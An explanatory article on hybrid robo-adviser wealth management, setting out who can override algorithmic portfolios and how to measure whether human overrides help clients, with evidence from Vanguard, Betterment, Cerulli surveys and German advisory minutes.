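# Do Human Reviewers Improve Algorithmic Advice? Evidence from Hybrid Wealth Management

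## What is hybrid wealth management, and who can change the algorithm's portfolio?

Hybrid wealth management combines a robo-adviser with a human financial adviser. The robo-adviser is software that turns a client's answers to a questionnaire into a proposed portfolio and then maintains that portfolio. The human adviser explains the proposal and, at some firms, can change it. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017), which regulates investment advisers, described robo-advisers as working online with "often limited human interaction" and noted that they owe clients the same legal duties as any other registered adviser.

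Hybrid services restore human interaction for a fee. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising*, report that the fund company Vanguard's hybrid service was the largest in the world in February 2019, with $115 billion in assets. Vanguard's advisory subsidiary reported $344.6 billion in July 2026, though that total includes purely automated accounts. Betterment (2026), a New York robo-adviser that sells access to human advisers as an extra, reported $65.1 billion for November 2025 in its client brochure.

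The arrangement also interests people who study the oversight of AI. Many plans for using AI safely have a person review a system's recommendation before it takes effect, and some laws require this. It is usually hard to tell whether the person helps. In wealth management, the recommendation is a number, such as 80% in stocks, the reviewer often has the authority to change it, and the result can be measured in dollars in the client's account. The comparison with AI in general is loose, because much of this software applies fairly simple rules that the firm's investment staff write and revise. Betterment makes limited use of generative AI. Since March 2026, a language model has been able to summarise the firm's advice on which type of account to open.

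No published study links records of advisers' overrides of robo-generated portfolios to those clients' later returns. An override here means a human decision that replaces the algorithm's recommendation with a different one. The available evidence comes from related arrangements, and interpreting it requires knowing who could change what in each one.

### One client's portfolio, step by step

Suppose a 45-year-old with $200,000 wants to retire at 67. She begins with an online questionnaire. Betterment asks what the money is for (retirement, education, an emergency fund, a major purchase or general investing) and when she expects to need it. For retirement, its model also uses tax rates, inflation, Social Security and likely future spending. Vanguard also asks about temperament. According to the brochure for its Digital Advisor and Personal Advisor services (Vanguard, 2024), it uses the answers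 to suggest one of five risk attitudes, from very conservative to very aggressive, for the client to consider.

People can already influence the portfolio at this point. Betterment does not check the answers independently. An adviser who persuades a nervous client to call herself "moderate" instead of "conservative" changes her portfolio without overriding the algorithm, so a log of overrides would not include the change.

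The software uses the client's answers to set a target mix of stocks and bonds. In the Vanguard service that Rossi and Utkus studied, the algorithm assigned each client to one of five glide paths, which are schedules for how much risk to hold as the goal gets nearer. Betterment bases its recommended mix on the goal and the time horizon, with more stocks for distant goals. In our example, the client's target is 80% stocks and 20% bonds.

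People at the firm also choose the funds, and their decisions apply to all clients at once. Betterment's investment committee decides which portfolio strategies to offer, and the firm builds its own portfolios from exchange-traded funds, which trade on an exchange like shares. Vanguard's (2026) brochure for its Personal Advisor Wealth Management service lists four index funds as the usual holdings for clients who choose passive investing: American stocks, international stocks, American bonds and international bonds. An index fund tracks a whole market instead of a manager's picks. The result is the standard portfolio, which the firm's algorithm or committee prescribes for her type of client.

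Standard portfolios rely on index funds for diversification, which means spreading money over investments that do not all rise and fall together. This reduces volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing around their average. For example, if two shares move independently and each has an expected return of 7% a year and a volatility of 20%, a portfolio with half in each still has an expected return of 7%, but its volatility is about 14% because some of the swings cancel.

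The Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, measures that gain. If safe government bills pay 3%, either share alone has a ratio of (7 − 3) / 20 = 0.20, and the pair has a ratio of (7 − 3) / 14.1 = 0.28. An adviser who moves a client into riskier assets may well raise the client's return while lowering the Sharpe ratio, so comparing returns alone can make an override look better than it is.

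In the Vanguard service that Rossi and Utkus studied, a human adviser went through the plan with the client before she signed up. The adviser could adjust the plan after hearing her reaction, but only within "standardized guardrails". The client then accepted the plan or rejected it. Once she accepted, trading was automatic.

The remaining task is rebalancing, which means trading back to the target after markets have moved the portfolio away from it. Betterment generally tolerates a drift of 3% in stock and bond portfolios. Our client starts with $160,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If stocks rise by 25% and bonds don't change, she has $200,000 in stocks out of $240,000, or 83.3%. On a simple count, that is 3.3 percentage points above her 80% target, which is over the limit. The software first uses any deposits, withdrawals or dividends to close the gap. If those aren't enough, it sells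 stocks and buys bonds, here about $8,000 worth. She can ask for rebalancing through cash flows only, and Betterment can postpone rebalancing when trading is heavy.

An early edit can affect a portfolio for years. Betterment automatically makes a client's mix more conservative as the goal approaches, but only if the client accepted the recommended mix. If the client in our example chooses 90% stocks at 45, the software will keep rebalancing her to 90% until somebody changes the setting. A fair evaluation would compare her choice with the portfolios she would have held over time under the automatic shift, because the gap at 60 may be much wider than the original ten points.

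An adviser can override the algorithm by changing one client's portfolio, a client can refuse or edit the proposed portfolio, and the firm can suspend the algorithm for everyone.

### Advisers who change one client's portfolio

Hybrid services give their human advisers very different powers. At Betterment, clients with at least $100,000 can pay for the Premium plan, which lets them book calls with the firm's financial consultants. To join, they must authorize the consultants to change their goals, investment strategy and mix of stocks and bonds, and to turn automated features on or off. But clients have to book the calls themselves, they will probably speak to several different consultants over time, and nobody on the team monitors the account between calls.

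In Vanguard's Wealth Management service, by contrast, an adviser helps settle the financial plan, but the firm changes the plan's strategy only with the client's input and consent. The firm gives at least 30 days' notice before swapping one fund for another and treats silence as agreement. It also checks the client's circumstances every year and assumes nothing has changed if she does not respond.

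Betterment also runs a service for independent advisers, who use its software for their own clients. In this service, the adviser recommends the mix of stocks and bonds, and may design a custom portfolio that Betterment neither reviews nor approves. The software still trades and rebalances. These advisers have more power than any of the others, but strictly speaking they have nothing to override, because the algorithm makes no recommendation for their clients.

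| Service | What the adviser may change | Client's part | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment Premium, 2026 | Goals, strategy, stock and bond mix, automated features | Grants authority on joining; can make most changes alone | Software rebalances; consultants do not monitor between calls |
| Vanguard Personal Advisor Wealth Management, 2026 | Helps to set the plan | Must consent to changes of strategy | Quarterly review, rebalancing if needed |
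| Vanguard Personal Advisor, 2024 | Helps to refine the plan and goals | Gives the firm discretion to trade | Algorithm monitors frequently |
| Betterment for independent advisers, 2026 | Recommends the mix; may design the portfolio and set drift limits | Agrees terms with the adviser | Software trades and rebalances |

Betterment charges 0.25% of assets a year for its automated service once a balance passes $24,000, and 0.65% for Premium, which adds access to a person. The difference of 0.40 percentage points comes to $800 a year on a $200,000 balance. Betterment waives the extra charge on balances above $1 million.

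Vanguard charges a smaller premium for an adviser. Its *Building on our low-cost, investor-first legacy* gives a gross fee of 0.35% for the index version of Personal Advisor, from which the firm deducts the revenue it keeps from the client's funds. In a 2025 comparison chart, Vanguard put the typical net fee at about 0.30%, against about 0.15% for the purely digital service, so the adviser costs our client roughly $300 a year. The two firms' prices are not strictly comparable, since Betterment's clients pay their funds' charges separately. As a rough threshold, a Betterment consultant who only changed portfolios would have to add 40 basis points a year, after adjusting for risk, to cover the extra fee. Most advisers also do other work, such as planning for tax and retirement income, so adding less than that would not make the service worthless.

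Advisers' pay may give them a different incentive. According to an SEC order against Vanguard's advisory subsidiary, between August 2020 and December 2023 the firm used bonuses, raises and sometimes promotions to reward its hybrid advisers for recommending that clients enrol and stay, and did not adequately disclose the conflict of interest. These rewards gave advisers a reason to keep clients content, which could mean correcting a bad portfolio or going along with a client's bad idea.

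### Clients who refuse or edit the proposal

Clients can veto the recommended portfolio nearly everywhere, but the form of the veto varies. A Betterment client can accept the recommended mix or choose another, and the firm shows her projected results for her choice. For certain goals, it later tells her if it considers that choice too aggressive or too cautious. Premium clients, who pay for a human adviser, can change most settings themselves but need a consultant to switch investment strategy, which other clients can do alone.

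Vanguard gives clients less control over their portfolios. Its 2024 agreement for discretionary services barred clients from placing their own trades in enrolled accounts. Wealth Management clients may ask to keep investments they already own, even when the firm judges that selling them is worth the cost and tax, as long as the resulting portfolio follows Vanguard's construction rules.

Refusing an algorithm's portfolio can be sensible or costly, depending on why the client refuses. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as the alternative. Suppose an automated portfolio loses 10% in a bad year while a human manager with a similar brief loses 12%, and the client moves her money to the human because she no longer trusts the software. If she has no other reason to switch, that is aversion. But if she rejects a portfolio with 80% in stocks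 because she expects to lose her job next spring, she is probably right to refuse, because she has private information, a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks.

Betterment warns that its online questions do not cover every part of a client's finances and that it does not use everything it collects. This is the best argument for involving a person, since a conversation can bring out facts the questions missed. The argument supports overrides based on facts about the client, but not those based on an adviser's hunch about where the market is going.

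### Firms that suspend the algorithm for everyone

On Friday 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment did not trade for its clients from the market's opening at 9:30 until noon. A company spokesman, Joe Ziemer, confirmed the times in ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) and added that Betterment never trades in the first half-hour, so the unusual part of the pause lasted about two hours. The firm, which then managed $4.8 billion, said it wanted to spare clients the higher cost of trading in a turbulent market, according to Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Shidler (2016), in *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*, quoted the firm's own message, in which Tom Kimberly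 wrote of having "elected to suspend trading".

Betterment told the outside advisers who used its platform about the trading pause but not its retail customers, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). This silence annoyed people as much as the pause did. American Banker's *Robo advisers Brexit trading freeze backfires* reports that rival digital advisers quickly declared that they had not stopped trading and would not. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) records that some investment professionals called the pause paternalistic, while others praised it as prudent.

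Eight months later the SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers. It suggests ways to meet existing duties, and the SEC noted that not every point would apply to every firm. Dorsey & Whitney's *Rise of the Machines* (2017), a law firm's summary, lists what the staff wanted clients to learn, including the algorithm's assumptions and limits, its risks, the fees, and how much people oversee individual accounts. The staff also suggested that firms describe any circumstances in which they would override the algorithm. Its example was a firm that halts trading or takes "other temporary defensive measures in stressed market conditions", which closely matches what Betterment did that morning. For clients who choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, the staff suggested pop-up boxes or alerts about suitability.

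Lawyers at Morgan Lewis objected to the wording, arguing that robo-advisers do not halt trading in securities but use their discretion over when to place orders, as any manager with that authority does. This seems legally right, and Betterment's decision did differ from the other overrides because it changed only the timing of orders and left every client's target portfolio alone. But from a client's point of view it was still an override, because people at the firm decided that the usual procedure should not apply, and an order that would normally have gone through at ten had to wait until noon.

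Firm-wide overrides are the easiest to notice and among the hardest to learn from. One halt may affect every account, but it is a single decision, and a lucky outcome would reveal little about the judgement behind it. The staff's list does not help much either, because it covers when a firm would override its algorithm but not how often the firm has done so or how clients fared.

In 2023 Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, in a case about how it described a feature that sells losing investments to reduce tax. Some of its materials referred to daily scans of client portfolios when the software had scanned them every other trading day. The SEC also found that the firm lacked policies reasonably designed to keep its disclosures about its algorithms accurate.

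Betterment's current rules allow it to delay trading without notice when markets become unstable, but not because it expects prices to rise or fall. If a delay lasts more than sixty consecutive minutes between 10:00 and 16:00, the firm promises to post a message to clients. Under that rule, the customers who heard nothing on the morning after the Brexit vote in 2016 should have received a notice soon after 11:00.

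## How can one tell whether an override helped the client?

An override helped the client if she ended up better off than she would have been with the counterfactual portfolio, the one she would have held had nobody changed the algorithm's recommendation. The effect of the override is her actual outcome minus the counterfactual one. Suppose an adviser moves the 45-year-old with $200,000 from 80% stocks to 60%. Her account returns 5% over the next year, and the 80% portfolio would have returned 6%. The override cost her one percentage point, or $2,000, even though she made money.

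In many other fields nobody can do this subtraction, because one of the two outcomes never happens. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only after hiring her. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives both examples and adds bail, where a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the decisions under study determined which outcomes anyone could see. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured on those cases alone may overstate how well a system works, for instance if the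 people denied bail would not have reoffended.

The index funds in the 80% portfolio have published prices, so the firm can work out what that portfolio would have been worth on any later date if the client had bought it. The calculation has to include the same deposits and withdrawals on the same days, apply the usual rebalancing and the automatic shift towards bonds, and deduct fund charges and tax. It also assumes that the client's trades don't move market prices, which is safe for $200,000 in index funds but less safe if a large firm moves all its clients at once.

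*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of comparison to professional fund managers, who had no algorithm to override. It covers 4.4 million trades in 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The paper compares each sale with raising the same cash by selling another holding at random, and each purchase with putting the money into a random stock that the manager already held. Adjusted for risk, purchases beat the random alternative by nearly 120 basis points over a year, while sales fell short of it by about 80.

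The average fund in that sample beat its benchmark index by about 2.6% a year, so its overall results would not have revealed the poor selling. A wealth client's total return can hide a bad override in the same way. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues compared sold stocks with the manager's other holdings rather than the market index, because a manager can only sell what is in the portfolio. By the same reasoning, the fair comparison for an override is the portfolio this client was about to receive, not the S&P 500 or the average client's account.

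If an adviser has influenced the client's questionnaire answers and the firm saves only the final recommendation, the counterfactual portfolio already includes that influence, so its measured effect is zero. To measure it, the firm needs the answers the client gave before she spoke to anyone.

### What market prices cannot show

One can calculate from prices what the 80% portfolio would have earned, but not whether the client would have kept it through a fall in the market. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2022) looked for panic selling in 653,455 American brokerage accounts. They defined a panic sale as a drop of at least 90% in a household account's stock holdings within a month, with at least half of the drop due to trading. Such sales are rare but three times as common in turbulent markets, according to The Irish Times' *Married, middle-aged male investors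 more likely to ‘freak out’*, and almost a third of the people who make them never return to risky assets.

This affects whether the adviser helped our client by cutting her stocks to 60%. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that stocks earn 5 points a year more than cash on average and bonds earn the same as cash. The 80% portfolio earns 4 points over cash and the 60% portfolio earns 3. If the client would have held either portfolio, the override costs her 1 point a year. If she would have sold the 80% portfolio in a panic and stayed in cash, but keeps the 60% portfolio, the override gains her 3 points a year from then on. If *p* is the probability that she would have panicked, the average effect is −1 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p*, which is positive when *p* is above one in four.

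*p* cannot be found in price data. An adviser who knows the client may have a decent idea of it, and such private information could justify an override. But any adviser whose cautious change lost money could make the same argument. To test it, the firm needs to know how often similar clients abandon the standard portfolio when nobody intervenes.

### Adding up the effects of review

Human review can affect clients' returns without changing a single portfolio, so an evaluation needs separate terms for the overrides and for everything else:

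**average effect of review = (override rate × average effect per override) + effect on client behaviour − cost of review**

Every term is in percentage points a year, averaged over all clients with a human adviser, including those whose portfolios the adviser left alone. The effect per override assumes the client would have kept either portfolio. Any change in whether she stays invested is counted only in the behaviour term, so that the sum doesn't include it twice.

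Suppose advisers override 10% of portfolios, and each override lowers the client's return by 0.8 points a year. Averaged over all clients, the effect is 10% × −0.8 = −0.08 points. Suppose the same advisers also persuade an additional 5% of clients not to sell, and the market earns 4 points a year more than cash. That adds 5% × 4 = 0.20 points. The total effect is +0.12 points a year before fees, or $240 on $200,000.

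Fees can turn the gain into a loss. At Vanguard, where the adviser adds about 0.15 percentage points to the typical fee, clients in this example would lose 0.03 points a year. At Betterment, where Premium costs 0.40 points more than the automated service, they would lose 0.28 points. This calculation excludes the value of any tax or retirement planning.

These advisers raise clients' total returns by 0.12 points, even though their overrides lower returns by 0.08, because the extra clients who stay add 0.20. The higher total is therefore not evidence of good investment judgement. Keeping the advisers but forbidding overrides would raise the total from 0.12 to 0.20, unless the overrides are the reason that some clients stay. If half of the extra clients stayed only because an adviser had adjusted their portfolios, a ban would avoid the 0.08-point loss but give up 0.10 points.

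The behaviour term also depends heavily on the years in the data. In a year when the market returns 20 percentage points less than cash, keeping an extra 5% of clients invested lowers the average return across all clients by one percentage point. An evaluation that ended in a crash would therefore make advisers' efforts to keep clients invested look very harmful, while one that began at the market's low would make them look better than they are.

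### How much data it takes

Even if the counterfactual portfolio is recorded perfectly, the difference between its returns and the overridden portfolio's may be due to luck. Tracking error is the standard deviation of that difference from year to year. The fund managers that Akepanidtaworn and colleagues studied had an average tracking error of about 5.7% a year against their benchmarks. An override would usually produce less. For example, moving ten percentage points of a portfolio from bonds to stocks produces a tracking error of about 2% a year, if stocks have a volatility of 20% and bonds barely move.

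Suppose an override truly adds 0.3 points a year, with a tracking error of 2%. Averaging the gap over *T* years shrinks the typical error from luck to 2/√*T*. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, the average has to be at least 1.96 times that error before an analyst treats it as more than luck. Solving for *T* gives

(1.96 × 2 / 0.3)² ≈ 171 years.

The 171-year figure is for one account, and even after that long, a real benefit of this size would pass the test only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 348 years. The counterfactual portfolio still greatly reduces the time needed, because both portfolios are exposed to the same market and most of the swings cancel out. An analyst who had only the account's own returns, with a volatility of 12%, would need over 6,000 years instead of 171.

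People in finance have long known that skill is hard to detect from investment results. In 1980, *Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning* simulated 100 portfolio managers over ten years, with ten programmed to outperform and ten to underperform. It concluded that the statistical techniques of the day could not detect good or bad performance at levels managers could realistically achieve. In 1991, *Measuring Market Timing Strategies* simulated people who switch between stocks and Treasury bills, which resembles an adviser cutting a client's stocks on a hunch. Most tests needed longer than a human lifetime to detect skill worth 2% a year. To show significant skill within four years, a market timer would have to beat the S&P 500 by at least 1% a month.

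A firm with thousands of clients can shorten the wait by pooling their accounts, since 171 accounts observed for one year contain as many account-years as one account observed for 171. This works only if the overrides are different bets. If every adviser cut stocks in the same month, the overrides all gain or all lose together, and 10,000 accounts provide little more information than one. With *N* accounts whose gaps have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), the time needed is 171 × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × ρ] years.

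| Overridden accounts | Unrelated (ρ = 0) | Slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | Much alike (ρ = 0.5) | Same bet (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 years | 171 years | 171 years | 171 years |
| 100 | 1.7 years | 19 years | 86 years | 171 years |
| 10,000 | under a week | 17 years | 85 years | 171 years |

Going from 100 accounts to 10,000 makes almost no difference if the overrides overlap even slightly. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues allowed for such overlap between managers and found that it mattered little, probably because the managers owned largely different stocks. Overlap is a bigger problem in a hybrid service. When a portfolio consists of four index funds, an override can do little except shift money among them, so many overrides will be versions of the same bet on stocks against bonds. Overrides that raise the stock share for some clients and lower it for others are more informative,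 and so are overrides from many years.

### Which outcome to compare

So far we have judged overrides by the client's return, which is the easiest outcome to measure but often the wrong one. In our earlier example, the adviser cut the client's stocks from 80% to 60%. If stocks again earn 5 points a year over cash, now with a volatility of 20%, and bonds behave like cash, the 80% portfolio earns 4 points over cash with a volatility of 16%, and the 60% portfolio earns 3 points with a volatility of 12%. The override therefore lowered her return by a point a year but left her Sharpe ratio unchanged at 0.25.

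Neither figure measures how well the portfolio suited her. If stocks fall by 40%, she loses $64,000 with the first portfolio and $48,000 with the second. That difference may hardly matter to someone with a safe job and twenty years to wait, but for someone about to lose her job and live on her savings, the smaller loss could be worth far more than a percentage point of return. Suitability is harder to measure than return because it depends on facts about the client's life that the firm may not have recorded. The best available check is whether the adviser wrote down a reason for the override at the time and whether the fact behind that reason turned out to be true.

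Returns should be compared after fees. If an adviser replaces a cheap index fund with one that costs half a percentage point more, the new fund has to return half a point more before fees just to break even.

Retention is popular with firms because it is easy to count and profitable, but it is a poor measure of the client's welfare. A client who leaves to buy the same index funds elsewhere for a lower fee counts as a failure even though she is better off. An adviser can also raise retention by agreeing with whatever the client wants. Retention helps the client only if she would otherwise have done something worse, so the firm should record where departing clients put their money as well as how many left.

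An evaluator should choose the main outcome before seeing the results, because a firm that can choose its measure afterwards will usually find one that favours its advisers. If overrides had no real effect on any of five independent measures, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5% level. The true figure would differ for return, Sharpe ratio, fees, suitability and retention, because they are not independent.

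### Why overridden clients make a bad comparison group

Comparing clients whose portfolios an adviser changed with clients whose portfolios nobody changed can be misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. This is the problem of selection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advisers mostly override for nervous clients, raising their share in stocks from the algorithm's 40% to 50%. Everyone else has 80% in stocks, and the rest of each portfolio is in bonds. In a year when stocks return 15% and bonds 3%, the overrides raise the nervous clients' return by 1.2 points, from 7.8% to 9.0%. The other clients earn 12.6%, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the overrides lowered returns by 3.6 points.

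Pricing each client's own counterfactual portfolio removes that error. A shadow portfolio is a counterfactual portfolio that the firm records on the day of the recommendation and then maintains on paper under the usual rules. Recording it that day also stops anyone from picking a convenient comparison later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers run an algorithm in the background and log what it would have recommended, even when the human never sees the output.

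Shadow portfolios can be used to estimate the override term of the sum, but not the behaviour term. Clients who get a lot of attention from an adviser may be the ones who asked for it, and people who ring their adviser in a crash may be more likely to sell, or more committed to staying, than people who don't. Their later decisions are therefore weak evidence of the conversation's effect. Even the override term covers only the clients whose portfolios advisers chose to override. If advisers override 2% of portfolios because those clients have unusual circumstances, a good result for them is no reason to encourage overrides for the other 98%.

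Random assignment deals with the behaviour term. If a firm randomly chooses which clients get a human adviser, the two groups will be alike on average in temperament, wealth and everything else, so any later difference in who stays invested must come from the adviser or from chance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal experiment, in which clients receive identical portfolios and are randomly assigned to a software or human manager. The paper's Vanguard data came close in one respect, because scheduling and workload determined which adviser a new client got. These data can be used to compare advisers with one another, but not to compare having an adviser with having none.

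A third design randomises permission to override. Every client gets an adviser, but advisers may change the portfolios of only a randomly chosen half. The evaluator then has to compare everyone in the two groups, including clients whose portfolios the adviser could have changed but didn't, because dropping them would reintroduce the selection problem. If the group open to overrides does 0.08 points worse and advisers overrode 10% of its portfolios, the estimate is −0.08 / 0.10 = −0.8 points per override.

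That division is valid only if the permission affects clients solely through the overrides. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, needed a similar assumption for a trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly selected cases. They could defend it because the arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. But a wealth client talks to her adviser, and she will probably notice if the adviser can never change her portfolio when she asks. She may leave for that reason alone. The comparison between the two whole groups is still valid, but the evaluator can no longer attribute all the difference to the changed portfolios.

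Evaluating overrides is much easier in wealth management than in the bail setting that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied. Their design can estimate the difference between a judge with the algorithm and a judge without it. It can only give a range for how the algorithm would perform alone, because nobody sees what the people who had to post cash bail would have done without that condition. A wealth manager with shadow portfolios can calculate how the algorithm's recommendation would have performed for every client.

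Randomising client by client has a further weakness, because the same adviser handles both kinds of client and learns from each. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm. Users may start to accept everything it recommends, grow tired of it and ignore it, or learn when to trust it. They show that in each of these cases, a trial that randomises single decisions can give a biased estimate of the effect of full adoption.

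Wang and Baiocchi split the total effect into an immediate effect from first using the algorithm and a habituation effect from repeated use. If an adviser's clients gain 0.2 points when the adviser starts using the algorithm and lose 0.3 as the adviser stops checking it, the total is −0.1, but a short trial would have made the algorithm look beneficial. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning decision-makers to always have the algorithm, never have it, or gain or lose it at staggered dates. This design also shows whether people decide worse without the algorithm after relying on it.

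A hybrid firm could adapt that plan by giving some advisers the power to override and withholding it from others, with staggered changes in between. The estimates would be less precise, because a firm with 50,000 clients and 300 advisers has only 300 units to randomise, and clients who share an adviser tend to share that adviser's opinions about the market. Shadow portfolios recover some of the lost precision, because the override term is exactly zero, with no noise, for every client whose portfolio the adviser left alone.

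## How often do advisers depart from the standard portfolio, and what follows?

No hybrid firm appears to publish how often its advisers override the algorithm. The 2016 *Report on Digital Investment Advice* from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, gives no override rate either, although it drew on discussions with financial firms, software vendors and foreign regulators. Its guidance is about supervising the tools, and it recommends training financial professionals to recognise when a tool may not be appropriate for a client. An adviser who decides that a tool is inappropriate will usually override it, so FINRA clearly expected overrides.

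*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which bankers had the final say over AI assessments. Their departure rate was about 30%, which is the nearest figure for AI advice. The other figures are for advisers who depart from a standard that people set, usually a head office or an investment committee. They are weak evidence of how advisers treat software, but they show why advisers depart from a standard.

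### Advisers who alter head-office portfolios

Many American advisers start from a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of funds designed by a head office or an outside manager. In *Advisors Leverage Model Portfolios to Move Upmarket* (2025), the industry research firm Cerulli Associates calls advisers "outsourcers" if they use these models unadjusted and "insourcers" if they build a portfolio for each client.

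According to Financial Planning's *Models slowly but surely gaining ground with advisors, Cerulli says*, 21% of advisory practices rely mainly on outside models but modify them, and 66% build their own portfolios, either for each client or as a set for the whole practice. If the remaining 13% use outside models unchanged, about three in five of the practices that start from an outside model modify it (21 out of 34).

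The 60% figure is not an override rate, because a practice that replaces one fund for all its clients counts the same as one that redesigns every portfolio. The survey also relies on self-reports. Still, it suggests that advisers who are free to change the standard portfolio often do.

More advisers now face this choice. Financial Planning reports that outsourcers controlled 13% of adviser-managed assets, up from 9% in 2021. Models from outside providers held $934 billion at the end of March 2026, 46% more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *2026 US Model Portfolio Landscape*.

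Frederick Pickering, an analyst at Cerulli, compared the packaged portfolios designed by American brokerage firms' head offices with those that advisers had adjusted or built themselves, over the five years to the end of 2014. The head-office portfolios gained 36.7%, the adjusted ones 33.7%, and the adviser-built ones 33.5%, according to InvestmentNews' *Cerulli finds that financial advisers do better when sticking with in-house products* (2016). The adjusted portfolios therefore returned about half a percentage point a year less than the head-office ones, or $6,000 less over five years on $200,000.

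Pickering thought the human element might have mattered most, because advisers sometimes moved clients into cash when markets fell while the head office stayed invested. The quarterly figures in the article don't support this very well. In the second quarter of 2010, the head office's packaged portfolios lost 6.6% and the advisers' portfolios lost 6.0%. In the next quarter they gained 8.4% and 7.2%, which left the packaged portfolios up 1.2% over the two quarters and the advisers' portfolios up 0.8%. The advisers did better in the second half of 2011. Their portfolios fell 9.5% and then rose 4.5%, for a loss of 5.4%, while the packaged portfolios fell 10.6% and then rose 5.4%, for a loss of 5.8%. Together, these four quarters account for almost none of the five-year gap.

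The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that the advisers held less in stocks. In each of those quarters, their portfolios rose or fell between 83% and 91% as much as the packaged ones. Someone who had put 90% of her money in the packaged portfolio and left 10% in cash earning nothing would have gained 33.0% over the five years, close to what the advisers delivered. Markets rose strongly in that period, so taking less risk meant earning less. The two sets of portfolios may have had similar Sharpe ratios, but the article doesn't report them. The advisers may also have had more cautious clients, in which case lower risk with a lower return could have been what those clients wanted.

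### What German advisers wrote down

Much better evidence on why advisers depart comes from Germany, where the law required advisers from January 2010 to write minutes of every meeting at which they gave investment advice, recording the products they discussed, what they recommended and why. *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) links the minutes of 16,933 meetings at a large branch bank between January 2010 and November 2013 to the clients' holdings and trades. The data cover 6,204 clients and 429 advisers. The clients were ordinary savers, more than half of them over 65, with a median portfolio of about €40,000. The researchers excluded clients with €500,000 or more.

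The bank's standard was a list of actively managed funds chosen by its central investment committee. Some were the bank's own balanced funds, which hold both stocks and bonds and come in versions for different risk categories. These were the closest thing the bank had to a standard portfolio. The list included no single stocks or index funds. The bank asked its advisers to recommend from the list but let them discuss anything else a client brought up. No algorithm proposed a portfolio, so these advisers were departing from the committee's choices. An adviser who never considered the list for a client counts the same as one who considered and rejected it.

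Of 25,200 buy recommendations, 59% came from the list and 41% did not. Few of these departures came from clients' own ideas. The researchers searched the minutes for phrases such as "client insists" and "own research", checked the hits by hand, and counted an idea only if the client had a definite investment in mind. Such ideas led to just over 2% of all recommendations, which would be only about one departure in twenty even if none of those investments was on the list.

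Most of the other departures look unremarkable. About 29% of all recommendations were for something other than a fund, including 20% for bonds and only 2% for single stocks. Because the list contained only funds, every bond recommendation was a departure, and bonds made up roughly half of the departures. A bond may suit a cautious pensioner. Advisers also took account of what clients already owned. For every extra ten percentage points of a client's holdings in bonds, the chance of a recommendation from the list fell by one to two percentage points.

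Hackethal and colleagues studied the narrower question of what happens to clients who bring their own ideas. They did not calculate how the 41% performed against the products on the list.

### Giving clients what they ask for

About 8% of the clients, 472 people, brought an investment idea to at least one meeting. One had chosen a Jamaican bond for his €18,000. Another had found Nestlé online and asked what the bank thought of it, and a third wanted an investment because his son had it. In an example record dated 2011, a client asks about speculating on a single stock, and the adviser names the carmaker Daimler. The adviser then notes that a German fund would be more conservative, and that the client already owns a lot of Daimler stock and wants more.

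Hackethal and colleagues call this pandering, which means recommending what will please the client instead of what the adviser thinks best. They compare it to doctors prescribing antibiotics for viral illnesses because patients insist. Advisers were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend something from the list to clients with ideas than to others. The gap shrank to 7 points after controlling for the client's wealth, age, risk tolerance, existing holdings and adviser.

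Advisers deferred most to clients who already held many single stocks. Recommendations that came from a client's own idea were more likely than others to be for a single stock, by about 9 percentage points if the client owned no single stocks and about 26 points if single stocks already made up half of the portfolio. A diversified fund would have done far more good for the second kind of client.

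Commissions don't explain this, because the advisers earned a fixed salary and variable pay could not exceed 10% of the total. But the variable part typically depended partly on client satisfaction surveys. Advisers may also have worried about losing business, since clients with ideas were often used to trading without an adviser. The bank surveyed about 1,600 of the study's clients, and those with ideas were as satisfied as everyone else.

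Their portfolios differed, though. The table compares clients who brought at least one idea with clients who brought none, after adjusting for risk tolerance, age, wealth, bank branch and a few other traits. Alpha is the part of a portfolio's return not explained by its exposure to broad influences, such as the overall stock market.

| Outcome | Average client | Difference for clients with ideas | Distinguishable from luck? |
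|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in single stocks | 8% | +2.6 points | Yes |
| Share of stock holdings in German companies | 20% | +4.1 points | Yes |
| Yearly running costs of funds | 0.9% | −0.02 points | No |
| Yearly return after costs | 2% | −0.08 points | No |
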